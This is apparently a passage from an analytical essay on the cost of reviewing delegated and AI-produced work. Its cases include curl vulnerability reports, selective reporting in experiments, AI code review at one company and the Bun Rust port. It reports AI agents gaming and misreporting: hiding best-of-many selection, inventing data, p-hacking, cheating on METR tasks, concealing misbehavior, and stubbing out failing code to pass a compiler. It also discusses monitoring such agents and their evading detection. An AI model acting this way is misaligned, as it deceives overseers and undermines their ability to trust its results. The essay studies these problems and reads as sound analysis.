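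One commenter replies that a reviewer of delegated work doesn't have to judge every possible program. If she asks for a program that halts and receives one she can't judge, she can ask for another. An author who wants to satisfy her will write one that obviously halts. The commenter also argues that although it's extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, it's quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could therefore help oversee other AI systems by pointing out problems.

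Wentworth's argument shows that no checker can handle everything, and that a task can be easy to do even if its results are hard to check. It doesn't show that checking is hard when the author tries to make it easy. The reply shows that a reviewer can limit her review time by refusing difficult cases, as long as the author can deliver something easier to check. For many tasks, nobody knows whether an easier version exists.

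curl's experience supports part of the commenter's claim about security problems. With a working reproducer, the team can confirm a fault in minutes, though deciding whether it matters may take hours. But the claim is only about correct reports, and a maintainer doesn't know in advance which reports are correct. In early 2025, about nineteen out of twenty were not genuine vulnerabilities, and the team spent most of its review time on those.

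The two also disagree about deception. Wentworth points out that a dishonest author would look for work that seems easy to check but isn't, and the reviewer would have no reason to send it back. The commenter expects that someone else could then explain the trick, and asks for examples of vulnerabilities that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggests looking for them in a contest for obfuscated C code. The commenter replies that laypeople can fairly quickly recognize the tricks in entries to a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking C code, once someone points them out. Another reader objects that finding and fixing one problem after another never shows that the code has none left. Curl published 51 vulnerabilities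 in the five months after the scan, which makes this objection hard to dismiss.

### The cost of sending work back

A reviewer who rejects whatever is hard to check saves time but will also reject some good work. As an invented example, suppose curl's team receives 100 reports, 15 of which describe real vulnerabilities, and reads only those with a working reproducer. If 60 reports have one, including 12 of the real ones, the team skips 40 reviews. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per review, it saves 60 to 480 person-hours and misses three vulnerabilities.

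A rule that demands a reproducer would turn away fewer reports of real flaws if reporters respond by adding one, and AI tools have made that much easier. But it would still turn away a larger share of reports about flaws that are hard to reproduce, however serious they are. Some flaws appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment, like the double charge in the payment service, and others only on unusual hardware. curl runs on 28 processor architectures, and a reporter may not have the one where the flaw appears.

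A missed vulnerability also stays in the program, where an attacker may find it. Stenberg rejects the common suggestion to ignore AI-written reports, because many describe real problems and ignoring those would leave users exposed. The team can't dismiss minor vulnerabilities either. If it refuses to register a real one in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

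During the July pause, the team turned away every security report, and review time fell to zero for a month. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached him by email. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether it had given attackers an advantage, but wrote that he would be surprised if it had.

A reviewer checking a claim that software has no vulnerabilities can ask for software that is easier to verify. Many websites do something like this when they let users format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the language of web pages. Plenty of HTML is harmless, but it's hard to verify that a particular piece is, so the sites refuse all of it, and users lose the features the simpler format lacks.

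curl's maintainers have been simplifying their own code by splitting up complicated functions. In less than ten months, they reduced the score of the most complex function from 100 to 59 on a standard measure, and the average from 20.8 to 15.9. Stenberg believes that simpler code is generally good for security, but says it's probably too early to measure any benefit.

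## Results that depend on how the search was done

A curl maintainer who runs a working reproducer doesn't need to know how many scripts the reporter tried first. For other short results, the number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose an engineer reports that changing one line makes a model train 1% faster, and her measurements support this. Those measurements are reasonable evidence if this was the only change she tested, but very weak evidence if it was the best of a hundred.

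### The best of many attempts

Training results vary from run to run, so a useless change sometimes looks good by luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of looking good and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of n useless changes looks good is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Useless changes tested | Chance that at least one looks good | Average number that look good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.95 = 5% | 0.05 |
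| 20 | 1 − 0.95^20 = 64.2% | 1 |
| 100 | 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4% | 5 |

After a hundred attempts, the engineer will almost certainly have something to report, even if none of her changes works. This can happen without any dishonesty if she reports only the changes that seemed to work.

A reviewer who knows the number of attempts can ask for stronger evidence. If he accepts only results that a useless change would reach 0.05% of the time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is back to about 5%. But a small, real improvement may not meet this stricter standard.

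Attempts can be hard to count because researchers can get another chance at a good result without trying a new change. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many ways this happens, such as switching to another model version after seeing the first results, testing several metrics and reporting the best, or excluding runs afterwards. An engineer who tries 20 changes and measures each in five ways has up to 100 chances of a lucky result. Preregistration means writing down these choices before the experiment, so that a reviewer can compare the plan with the report. Without such a plan, the reviewer depends on the search record, which may be incomplete. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, typical systems don't record the comparisons they discard.

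### Testing the winner again

The reviewer can also ignore the hundred attempts and test the winning change once more. If the change is useless, it has a 5% chance of looking good in the new run, whether it was the engineer's first idea or her hundredth. This test takes one run instead of a hundred, and the reviewer only has to start it and read the result.

A fresh test works only if the engineer doesn't keep sending candidates until one passes. If she submits five useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The reviewer therefore has to count the fresh tests, which is easy because he runs them himself.

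If the attempts all used the same test tasks, the fresh test also needs new tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports 5,024 runs of small coding agents. Three modified agents came first in their initial comparisons, but on new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The +4.10 gain did not pass the test across different software projects, so the paper doesn't call it an improvement. It says that with 96 runs per version, the leader in such a comparison "is ahead by selection". The experiments had also nearly used up the supply of validated tasks, so fresh tests can run out.

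One run is often not enough to confirm a gain, as with the one-percent gains in the NanoGPT speedrun. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade takes about 21 runs with each model. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain and the noise, not on how many ideas failed earlier. In that paper's experiments, the agents' gains shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year than the one the agents had tuned on. Some of that drop may come from differences between the years rather than lucky choices during tuning.

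### AI agents that report their best run

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, describe a machine learning case that Owen documented earlier that year. In an evaluation called InnovationEval, AI agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond what the task allowed.

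An experiment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows how such selection can be built into a system. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train models on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose between them, and keep the third (the test data) for one final measurement. If they also use the test data to choose, the final score is too high for the same reason that the best of a hundred useless changes looks good by chance.

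Luo and colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers. Both score their own experiments to decide which ones to develop or report. The researchers gave each system sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so that the experiment that ranked best on training and validation ranked worst on the test. A system that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before.

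| | Chose the best experiment by training and validation | Chose the worst experiment by training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original results | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original results | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

A reader of the finished paper sees a single test score and can't tell whether the system used the test data once or many times.

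Agents also misjudge their own results during a search. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzed the records of eight agent runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, which included 310 experiments with logged results. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16% beat the run's previous best, but later experiments built on 91%.

How often agents select favorable results depends heavily on the situation. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to do so in one setting, but in another they p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses, trying different ones until one gave the desired result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps company staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended leaving out days with unfavorable readings. The paper also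 notes that agents make additional comparisons very easy to run. A one-line result from an agent may therefore come from many more attempts than the same line from a person.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A result can also be misleading because the worker took a shortcut. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

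The estimate depends mostly on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

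METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of others at the time.

The scoring program can't distinguish an answer the model copied from one it worked out, because the two may be identical. Someone has to look at what the model did during the run, as METR's reviewers do with runs flagged for reward hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. METR doesn't say how many hours the reading took. But misclassifying a run on one of the long tasks could change the estimate considerably, so reviewers need to take their time with those runs, which are also likely to have some of the longest records.

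### Side effects

An agent may also do something unrelated to the result during the search, such as deleting a file or changing a setting on another system, and still deliver a correct three-line fix. Reading the fix and running its tests wouldn't show this. The reviewer has to check the record of the agent's actions or the systems it had access to. He can't rely on the agent to tell him, since METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior.

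### How long the record takes to read

When a reviewer has to read the search record, review time increases in proportion to the length of the search. Suppose the engineer spent 24 minutes on each of her hundred training changes, or forty hours in all, and a reviewer needs three minutes to read the record of each. He spends five hours reading the record and a few seconds reading the changed line. If she had tried two hundred changes, he would need ten hours, although the result would still be one line.

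The length of an AI agent's search record can differ greatly from the length of the task. If a task takes a person forty hours and a hundred attempts, and an agent tries a thousand changes, reading the agent's record at three minutes per change takes fifty hours, longer than the person took to do the task. For training changes, the reviewer can avoid most of that reading by running a fresh test. This also exposes some shortcuts, if he runs the result somewhere the shortcut doesn't work. But a fresh test can't detect side effects, and it doesn't help METR, which needs to know how the model reached its answers.

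*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a complete review of two long research projects by AI agents. The reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Their papers were honest about this, but the reviewers could be sure of that only because they had read the records.

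### Summaries

The quickest alternative is to read the agent's own summary. For a forty-hour search, reading a one-page summary might take three minutes instead of five hours. But the agent decides what to include, and the InnovationEval agents mostly left out the fact that would have changed a reader's judgment. Luo and colleagues found similar omissions. In one project, Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data, and in another it invented a dataset to save time. It disclosed neither in the paper.

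A summary can also be wrong even if it omits nothing. An agent that sincerely reports every apparent improvement in the speedrun will mostly report changes that did not beat its best result. A summary is more useful if it points to the records of individual runs, because the reviewer can then check those runs and skip the rest, though he still won't learn about anything the agent left out.

### Automated readers

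A second AI model can read the whole record and flag problems for a person. Luo and colleagues tested this with 200 research projects, half of which contained biased selection of results. Given only the paper, the model classified 53.5% of the projects correctly, little better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 70% correctly. The share of biased projects it detected rose from 32% to 67%, while the share of other projects it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 27%.

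If 20 of 100 projects are biased, the model would, at those rates, flag about 13 of them and 22 sound ones. A reviewer would have to look into 35 projects instead of 100, and about seven biased projects would go undetected. The model also explains each verdict, which could shorten the work further. If the explanation identifies an unreported run, the reviewer can look it up in the log, much as an editor can check a wrong sign on a given page of a proof. When the model finds nothing, the reviewer has no specific place to check. The test used a 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model might do better.

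Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied whether the numbers in an agent's paper come from the experiments the paper describes. Searching the agent's files for a number is a poor check. It accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers, because these usually exist in the files but belong to a different experiment, metric or run.

One program uses fixed rules and the text around each number to identify the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined, so people would still have to check the rest. Rejecting the uncertified claims would be a mistake, since the annotators could trace 57% of them in one sample and 72% in another. An AI model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

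Results also depend on the choice of automated reader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model, in a different setup, judge the integrity of 30 papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge. The automated scores in *Open-Endedness Bench* were steadier, mostly changing by no more than 0.1 when the team repeated the evaluation or switched models. But steady scores can still be wrong, because different models can miss the same things.

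All of these readers also depend on an honest record. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so visible, and would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR credits OpenAI with, among other things, not training the model on its chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

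### Reading a sample

Reading a random tenth of the record takes a tenth of the time and is enough to estimate how many changes the engineer tried, since an error of ten or twenty attempts hardly affects the conclusion. But if the record contains one harmful action, the sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. METR could use a sample to estimate how often a model cheats, but it has to decide how to score each run to calculate a time horizon.

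A reviewer can do better by choosing which search records to read. If a result looks suspiciously good, the reviewer could start with the run that produced it and the runs just before it. None of the studies above measured how much time people save by sampling search records, or how many problems they miss.

### Records that need less reading

A reviewer can skip some of the reading if the system that runs the experiments also counts them. A training cluster, for example, can log every run automatically. The reviewer could then see from the log that there were a hundred attempts, provided the agent can't edit the log or train elsewhere. The log wouldn't show how many metrics the agent tried on each run.

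*Inference after coding agents* proposes selective replay, a method meant to detect when an AI agent has reported statistical results selectively and to correct the statistics accordingly. The paper's simulations and applications support the method. The paper argues that it is necessary because an agent's own caution about p-hacking can't provide a statistical guarantee. Selective replay corrects for selection, but a reviewer worried about side effects still has to check what the agent did.

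## Large code changes

A reviewer can often skip a long search record, but the code in a large change is harder to skip because all of it may run once he accepts it. Reading the invoice module takes ten hours at 200 lines an hour, and even then he may miss mistakes that show only when he compares distant parts of the code.

### Reading, dependencies and context

Suppose a function on line 80 of the module rounds the amount for each item to the nearest cent. On line 1,700, another function adds up these amounts and calculates the tax, although the tax office requires unrounded amounts. Each function looks right by itself. The reviewer will notice the mistake only if he remembers the rounding after eight more hours of reading, or if he traces the amounts on line 1,700 back to their source.

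A small change depends mostly on code that has been running for a while. In a large change, many of the connections are between new parts, so the reviewer can't assume that either part is correct. He will probably also read the change over several days, and each time he resumes he has to recall or reread some of what he had already understood.

A reviewer often doesn't know why the author made a change or how the surrounding code is supposed to behave. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this missing context as reviewers' main difficulty. A large change involves more decisions that need explaining, and an author who has worked on it for a week may no longer notice which ones do.

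Code review used to be slower and more formal. In 1976, Michael Fagan introduced inspections, in which a small team prepared individually, met under a moderator and checked the corrections afterwards. Kamalı and colleagues write that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. Votta later found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from careful reading rather than the meetings. Open-source projects then showed that small, frequent reviews could work without meetings. Today a programmer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code.

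Two hundred lines an hour is a rule of thumb for careful reading, so review times calculated from it are rough. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour needs half the calculated time, and one who traces every function call needs more.

Reviewers rarely have enough time to read a large change carefully. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each change, which is enough to read 200 lines carefully, and notices 60% of the faults in those lines and none in the rest. If faults are spread evenly, he finds 60% of them in a 200-line change but only 6% in a 2,000-line one. Skimming all 2,000 lines might turn up more of the obvious faults, but he would probably miss those that depend on lines far apart, such as lines 80 and 1,700.

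### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

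The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes stable differences between developers and anything that affected everyone at once. It can't rule out that eager developers changed their working habits in the same month they adopted the tools.

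Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two alternative methods gave smaller average effects, neither significant at the 5% level.

The raw increase was larger. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

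The company dealt with this mostly by having AI systems review the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People still reviewed more pull requests than before, because the total had tripled. If the earlier percentages apply to early 2025, 39 of every 100 pull requests then got a written comment from a person and 11 got no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. About 65 of the 310 got a written comment and about 99 got no human review, nine times as many as before.

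The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The changes were also getting larger, which should have given reviewers more to comment on, so many of the approvals probably followed a quick look. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, though, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to object to.

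These review figures describe one company over time, without a comparison group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. The rise in AI-written code is still the most plausible explanation. The share of pull requests that the company attributes to AI went from almost none to about 90% in the same period.

It is unclear how well automated reviews replace human ones. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no additional serious defects. That research studied AI-assisted reviewers, whereas about a third of the pull requests at this company had no human reviewer.

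### Elapsed time and reading time

He and colleagues also compared AI-labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-labeled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. That interval includes waiting, so the increase does not mean that reviewers spent 20% more time on them. Suppose a reviewer reads a change for 15 minutes at 4 p.m. and asks a question. The author answers the next morning, and the reviewer approves the change at noon after another 10 minutes. The change was in review for 20 hours, and the reviewer spent 25 minutes of that time on it.

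Waits can grow because the queue is longer, even if each review takes as long as before. The AI-labeled pull requests also waited about 15% longer for a human to start the first review. Later in the study, the company started approving some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for those changes without making anyone read faster.

The company's slowest reviews suggest a queue. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the threshold fell in 2026 because a smaller share received a written human comment.

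Other measures give mixed evidence about the effort per review. A study by He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-labeled pull requests but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The two studies used different samples, and AI may explain only some of the difference. A comment or a round can take two minutes or two hours, so neither study shows how long a change takes to read, or how that time grows with the size of the change. METR's post on its maintainer reviews doesn't give these times either.

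The closest available figure is reviewers' own estimate of their weekly review hours. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. The median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours a week. At 200 lines an hour, that is enough to review 1,200 to 2,000 lines, or at most one invoice module.

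At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026, or roughly 1,200 and 2,900 a week. If each developer there also had 6 to 10 hours a week for review and read as many lines as they wrote, they would have had to read 120 to 200 lines an hour in early 2025, about the speed of the guideline, and 290 to 480 by April 2026. This estimate combines data from two companies, and some of the lines are probably tests or routine edits that need less attention. Still, developers could have just about read everything carefully before the increase, and would have needed more than twice as much time after it.

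Using AI for review doesn't seem to solve this by itself. In the survey, people who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. That is only a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try it. Of those asked, 71% agreed that AI had shifted their reviews toward matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. When asked about verifying that a change addresses the right problem, 56% said they now spend more effort on it, and 15% said they don't.

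### What flat revert rates show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. If less human review let many more bad changes through, reverts would probably rise. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and it did not rise when a developer started using AI.

This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If many changes had immediately broken the product, people would probably have noticed and undone them.

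The fall in the share of pull requests that were reverts is much weaker evidence that nothing got worse. Programmers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, especially if later work depends on it. A security hole stays until someone finds it, and code that is needlessly hard to understand may never cause a revert at all. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's reverts had risen by a factor of 1.4 and total pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so the company had more reverts to deal with even though their share fell.

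Bug fixes grew faster, by a factor of 2.6. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. As an indirect test, they looked at what authors submitted in the week after merging an AI-labeled change. Authors were more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount. These authors seem to have been busier in general, without doing an unusual amount of repair work. The test can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary. Even its longest version covered only two weeks, and it misses fixes by other people.

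Even if quality did stay the same, there are several possible reasons. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human comments may seldom have prevented the kind of fault that leads to a revert. The company may also have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes, which would skew the comparison with unlabeled ones. A company thinking of reducing human review would draw a different conclusion from each explanation.

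### Moving Bun to another language

Most of the changes at that company were small enough for someone to read in under an hour. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged a change that added about a million lines to Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside the browser, which has more than 22 million downloads a month. He had written Bun in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the whole program in 11 days. Sumner has an interest in the project looking successful, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

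The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take about 2,700 hours, or 67 forty-hour weeks. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to read. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, which is roughly 6,000 hours if each works 2,000 hours a year. Reading all the code would therefore have taken between 45% and 84% as many hours as porting it by hand. Someone who read day and night for all 11 days would have covered about 5% of the merged change.

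Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, which produced a guide of about 600 lines. A second file listed how long each piece of memory had to remain valid. Sumner read over both and tried the translation on three files before applying it to all 1,448. A mistake in a rule could have spread to hundreds of files, so time spent on the guide was probably worth far more than the same time spent on any one file.

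AI agents did the line-by-line review. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong. They saw the change but not the writing agent's reasoning. In one case, the new Rust code called a library to close a connection, which the library does a moment later before freeing the memory involved. The Rust code had already freed that memory, so the library would have used it after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake from the change alone.

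The compiler also checked the translation, and at one point it reported about 16,000 errors. Because Sumner had asked the agents to get the code to compile, they at first removed some of these errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions so that the reviewing agents would reject such workarounds. Writing that change took him a few minutes, whereas to correct the stand-ins himself he would have had to find every one.

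The main check on the result was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and more than a million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript and run against Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run unmodified against the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because the tests could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct implementation has to pass. When the tests first ran on the company's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still did. Sumner merged the change once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

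He also compared parts of the Rust code with the Zig original himself. He says he read "a lot" of it, but not how many lines or for how many hours. The agents had translated the code almost line by line, so anyone who knew the old version could recognize the new one and had much less context to rebuild.

### What a million checks missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions in the Rust version. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

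In one of them, the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether a condition holds. Zig runs the function in every build of the program. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which release builds omit along with everything inside it. The function registered files for hot reloading, which updates a web page while a developer edits its code. Hot reloading therefore worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in the version that users received. A person comparing the two files could easily have missed the bug too, because the lines match almost word for word.

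Another regression appeared only in large projects. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an agent had left a placeholder in the code that sets the list's maximum size, which cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

A test can also fail because the port improved on the original. One test checked that a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting caused an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack space and could read the file, so the test failed. A person still has to decide whether a difference from the old behavior is a fault.

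Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raised a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million unreviewed lines when it had not caught the bugs in the Zig version. This is a good argument against relying on the tests alone, because they had already missed many memory errors and then missed the new mistakes that caused the 19 regressions.

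It is less persuasive against the whole process. The tests mainly had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, while the Rust compiler was supposed to prevent the memory errors. However, the compiler can't give its usual guarantees for code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which in July was about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Reading only those lines would take 135 hours, a large but manageable task, although a reviewer would often need to read the surrounding code too. The hosting company Prisma, which put the Rust version into production because it behaved better than the old one, says the unsafe code still needs auditing. It also thinks the translated code needs review, and the parts that don't follow normal Rust style need rework in pieces small enough for a person to understand.

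In May, Sumner was confident enough to merge the port but not to release it. Checking continued for months. The team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of automatically generated input to make it fail. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, which humans reviewed. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June. The first stable release followed on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), 98 days after the merge. The 11 days therefore include writing the port and passing the tests, but only part of the checking.

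### Code with nothing to compare against

Gergely thinks others can repeat the Bun port if they have an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and enough money for computing. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. A company building something new has no such test suite, and nobody knows the code yet.

Suppose a clinic asks for a new appointment system, and AI agents deliver 50,000 lines of code with several thousand tests. Reading the code would take 250 hours. All the tests pass, but the same agents wrote them. If the agents assumed that a canceled appointment becomes available to everyone immediately, the code will work that way and a test will confirm it. If the clinic wants to offer the time to patients on its waiting list first, a reviewer who doesn't know this would see nothing wrong in the code or the tests.

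If the agents had been replacing an old system that handled cancellations correctly, the clinic could have run both systems on last year's cancellations and looked for differences, without anyone needing to remember the rule. With a new system, someone who understands the clinic has to go through a description of the intended behavior and decide whether it is right. The description can be much shorter than the code, but it covers only the situations somebody thought to include, and people have to do all the work of reviewing it.

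Bun's developers wrote its tests over several years while building the original program. If a person had needed five minutes to decide what each of the 60,000 tests should expect, the suite would have taken about 5,000 hours, as long as reading the million lines of code once. The port could reuse the whole suite. A new system would need fewer tests at first, but all the time spent writing them would count toward its first large change.

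Parts of a new system may still have something to compare against. The clinic could check its invoices against examples from an insurer. Bun has borrowed tests from Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more of them than before. Node.js provides the expected behavior for Bun's compatibility features, even if their code is entirely new.

For everything else, reviewers can ask for smaller changes. Splitting a change of 2,000 lines into ten of 200 doesn't directly reduce reading time, but it lets the reviewer reject a bad design after the first 200 lines, before the other 1,800 depend on it. However, each part needs enough explanation to make sense by itself, and the reviewer may overlook connections between code in different changes.

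Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who described similar conditions for accepting AI-written changes. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who answers questions and remains responsible after the merge. A correct change can fail all of these conditions and be very slow to review. Meeting them reduces review time partly by shifting work from the reviewer to the change's author. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated this kind of shift among the most helpful strategies, along with more support for review from their organization.

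Organizations disagree about whether a person has to read the code. Newman and colleagues report that Debian and the security organization OWASP require human review of every pull request, while the software company StrongDM forbids it in the instructions to its agents. Under StrongDM's rule, review time for the appointment system would no longer include the 250 hours of reading, but someone would still have to find out what the clinic wants to happen when a patient cancels.

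## Professional reports and research papers

A reviewer of a market analysis or a legal memo has to read it, look up its sources and redo its calculations, because no test suite can check it. Even then, the reviewer may not know whether it leaves out something the client needed. GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on office tasks, is one of the few projects to have timed this kind of work.

### 404 minutes to do, 109 minutes to assess

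For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn work they had done into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a revenue forecast, slide deck or engineering drawing. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's deliverable with ones produced by AI models.

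These tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes to do and experts an average of 109 minutes to assess, or 27% as long. The professionals reported their own times, and several reviewers from the same occupation checked them and corrected errors. Software recorded how long each expert took to grade a question for the first time, so the 109 minutes include getting to know the request and its files.

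Neither figure exactly fits a manager's situation, because the experts ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables and wrote detailed justifications. A manager usually has only one deliverable to read, which should be quicker, but she can't compare it with a second version to see what might be missing. The time to do the tasks is also uncertain. A summary table in the same paper gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the 220 tasks, perhaps because it weights them differently. Using that average, assessing the work takes 19% as long as doing it.

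Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. An expert can therefore spend 109 minutes grading a deliverable and reach a judgment that another expert doesn't share.

A single average ratio says nothing about how review time grows with task length. Suppose there are only two tasks, one of 100 minutes and one of 708, which average 404 minutes. Each of the following patterns gives an average review time of 109 minutes:

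| Review time | 100-minute task | 708-minute task | Prediction for a forty-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every task | 109 minutes | 109 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Proportional to task length | 27 minutes | 191 minutes | 10.8 hours |
| Proportional to the square of task length | 4 minutes | 214 minutes | 41 hours |

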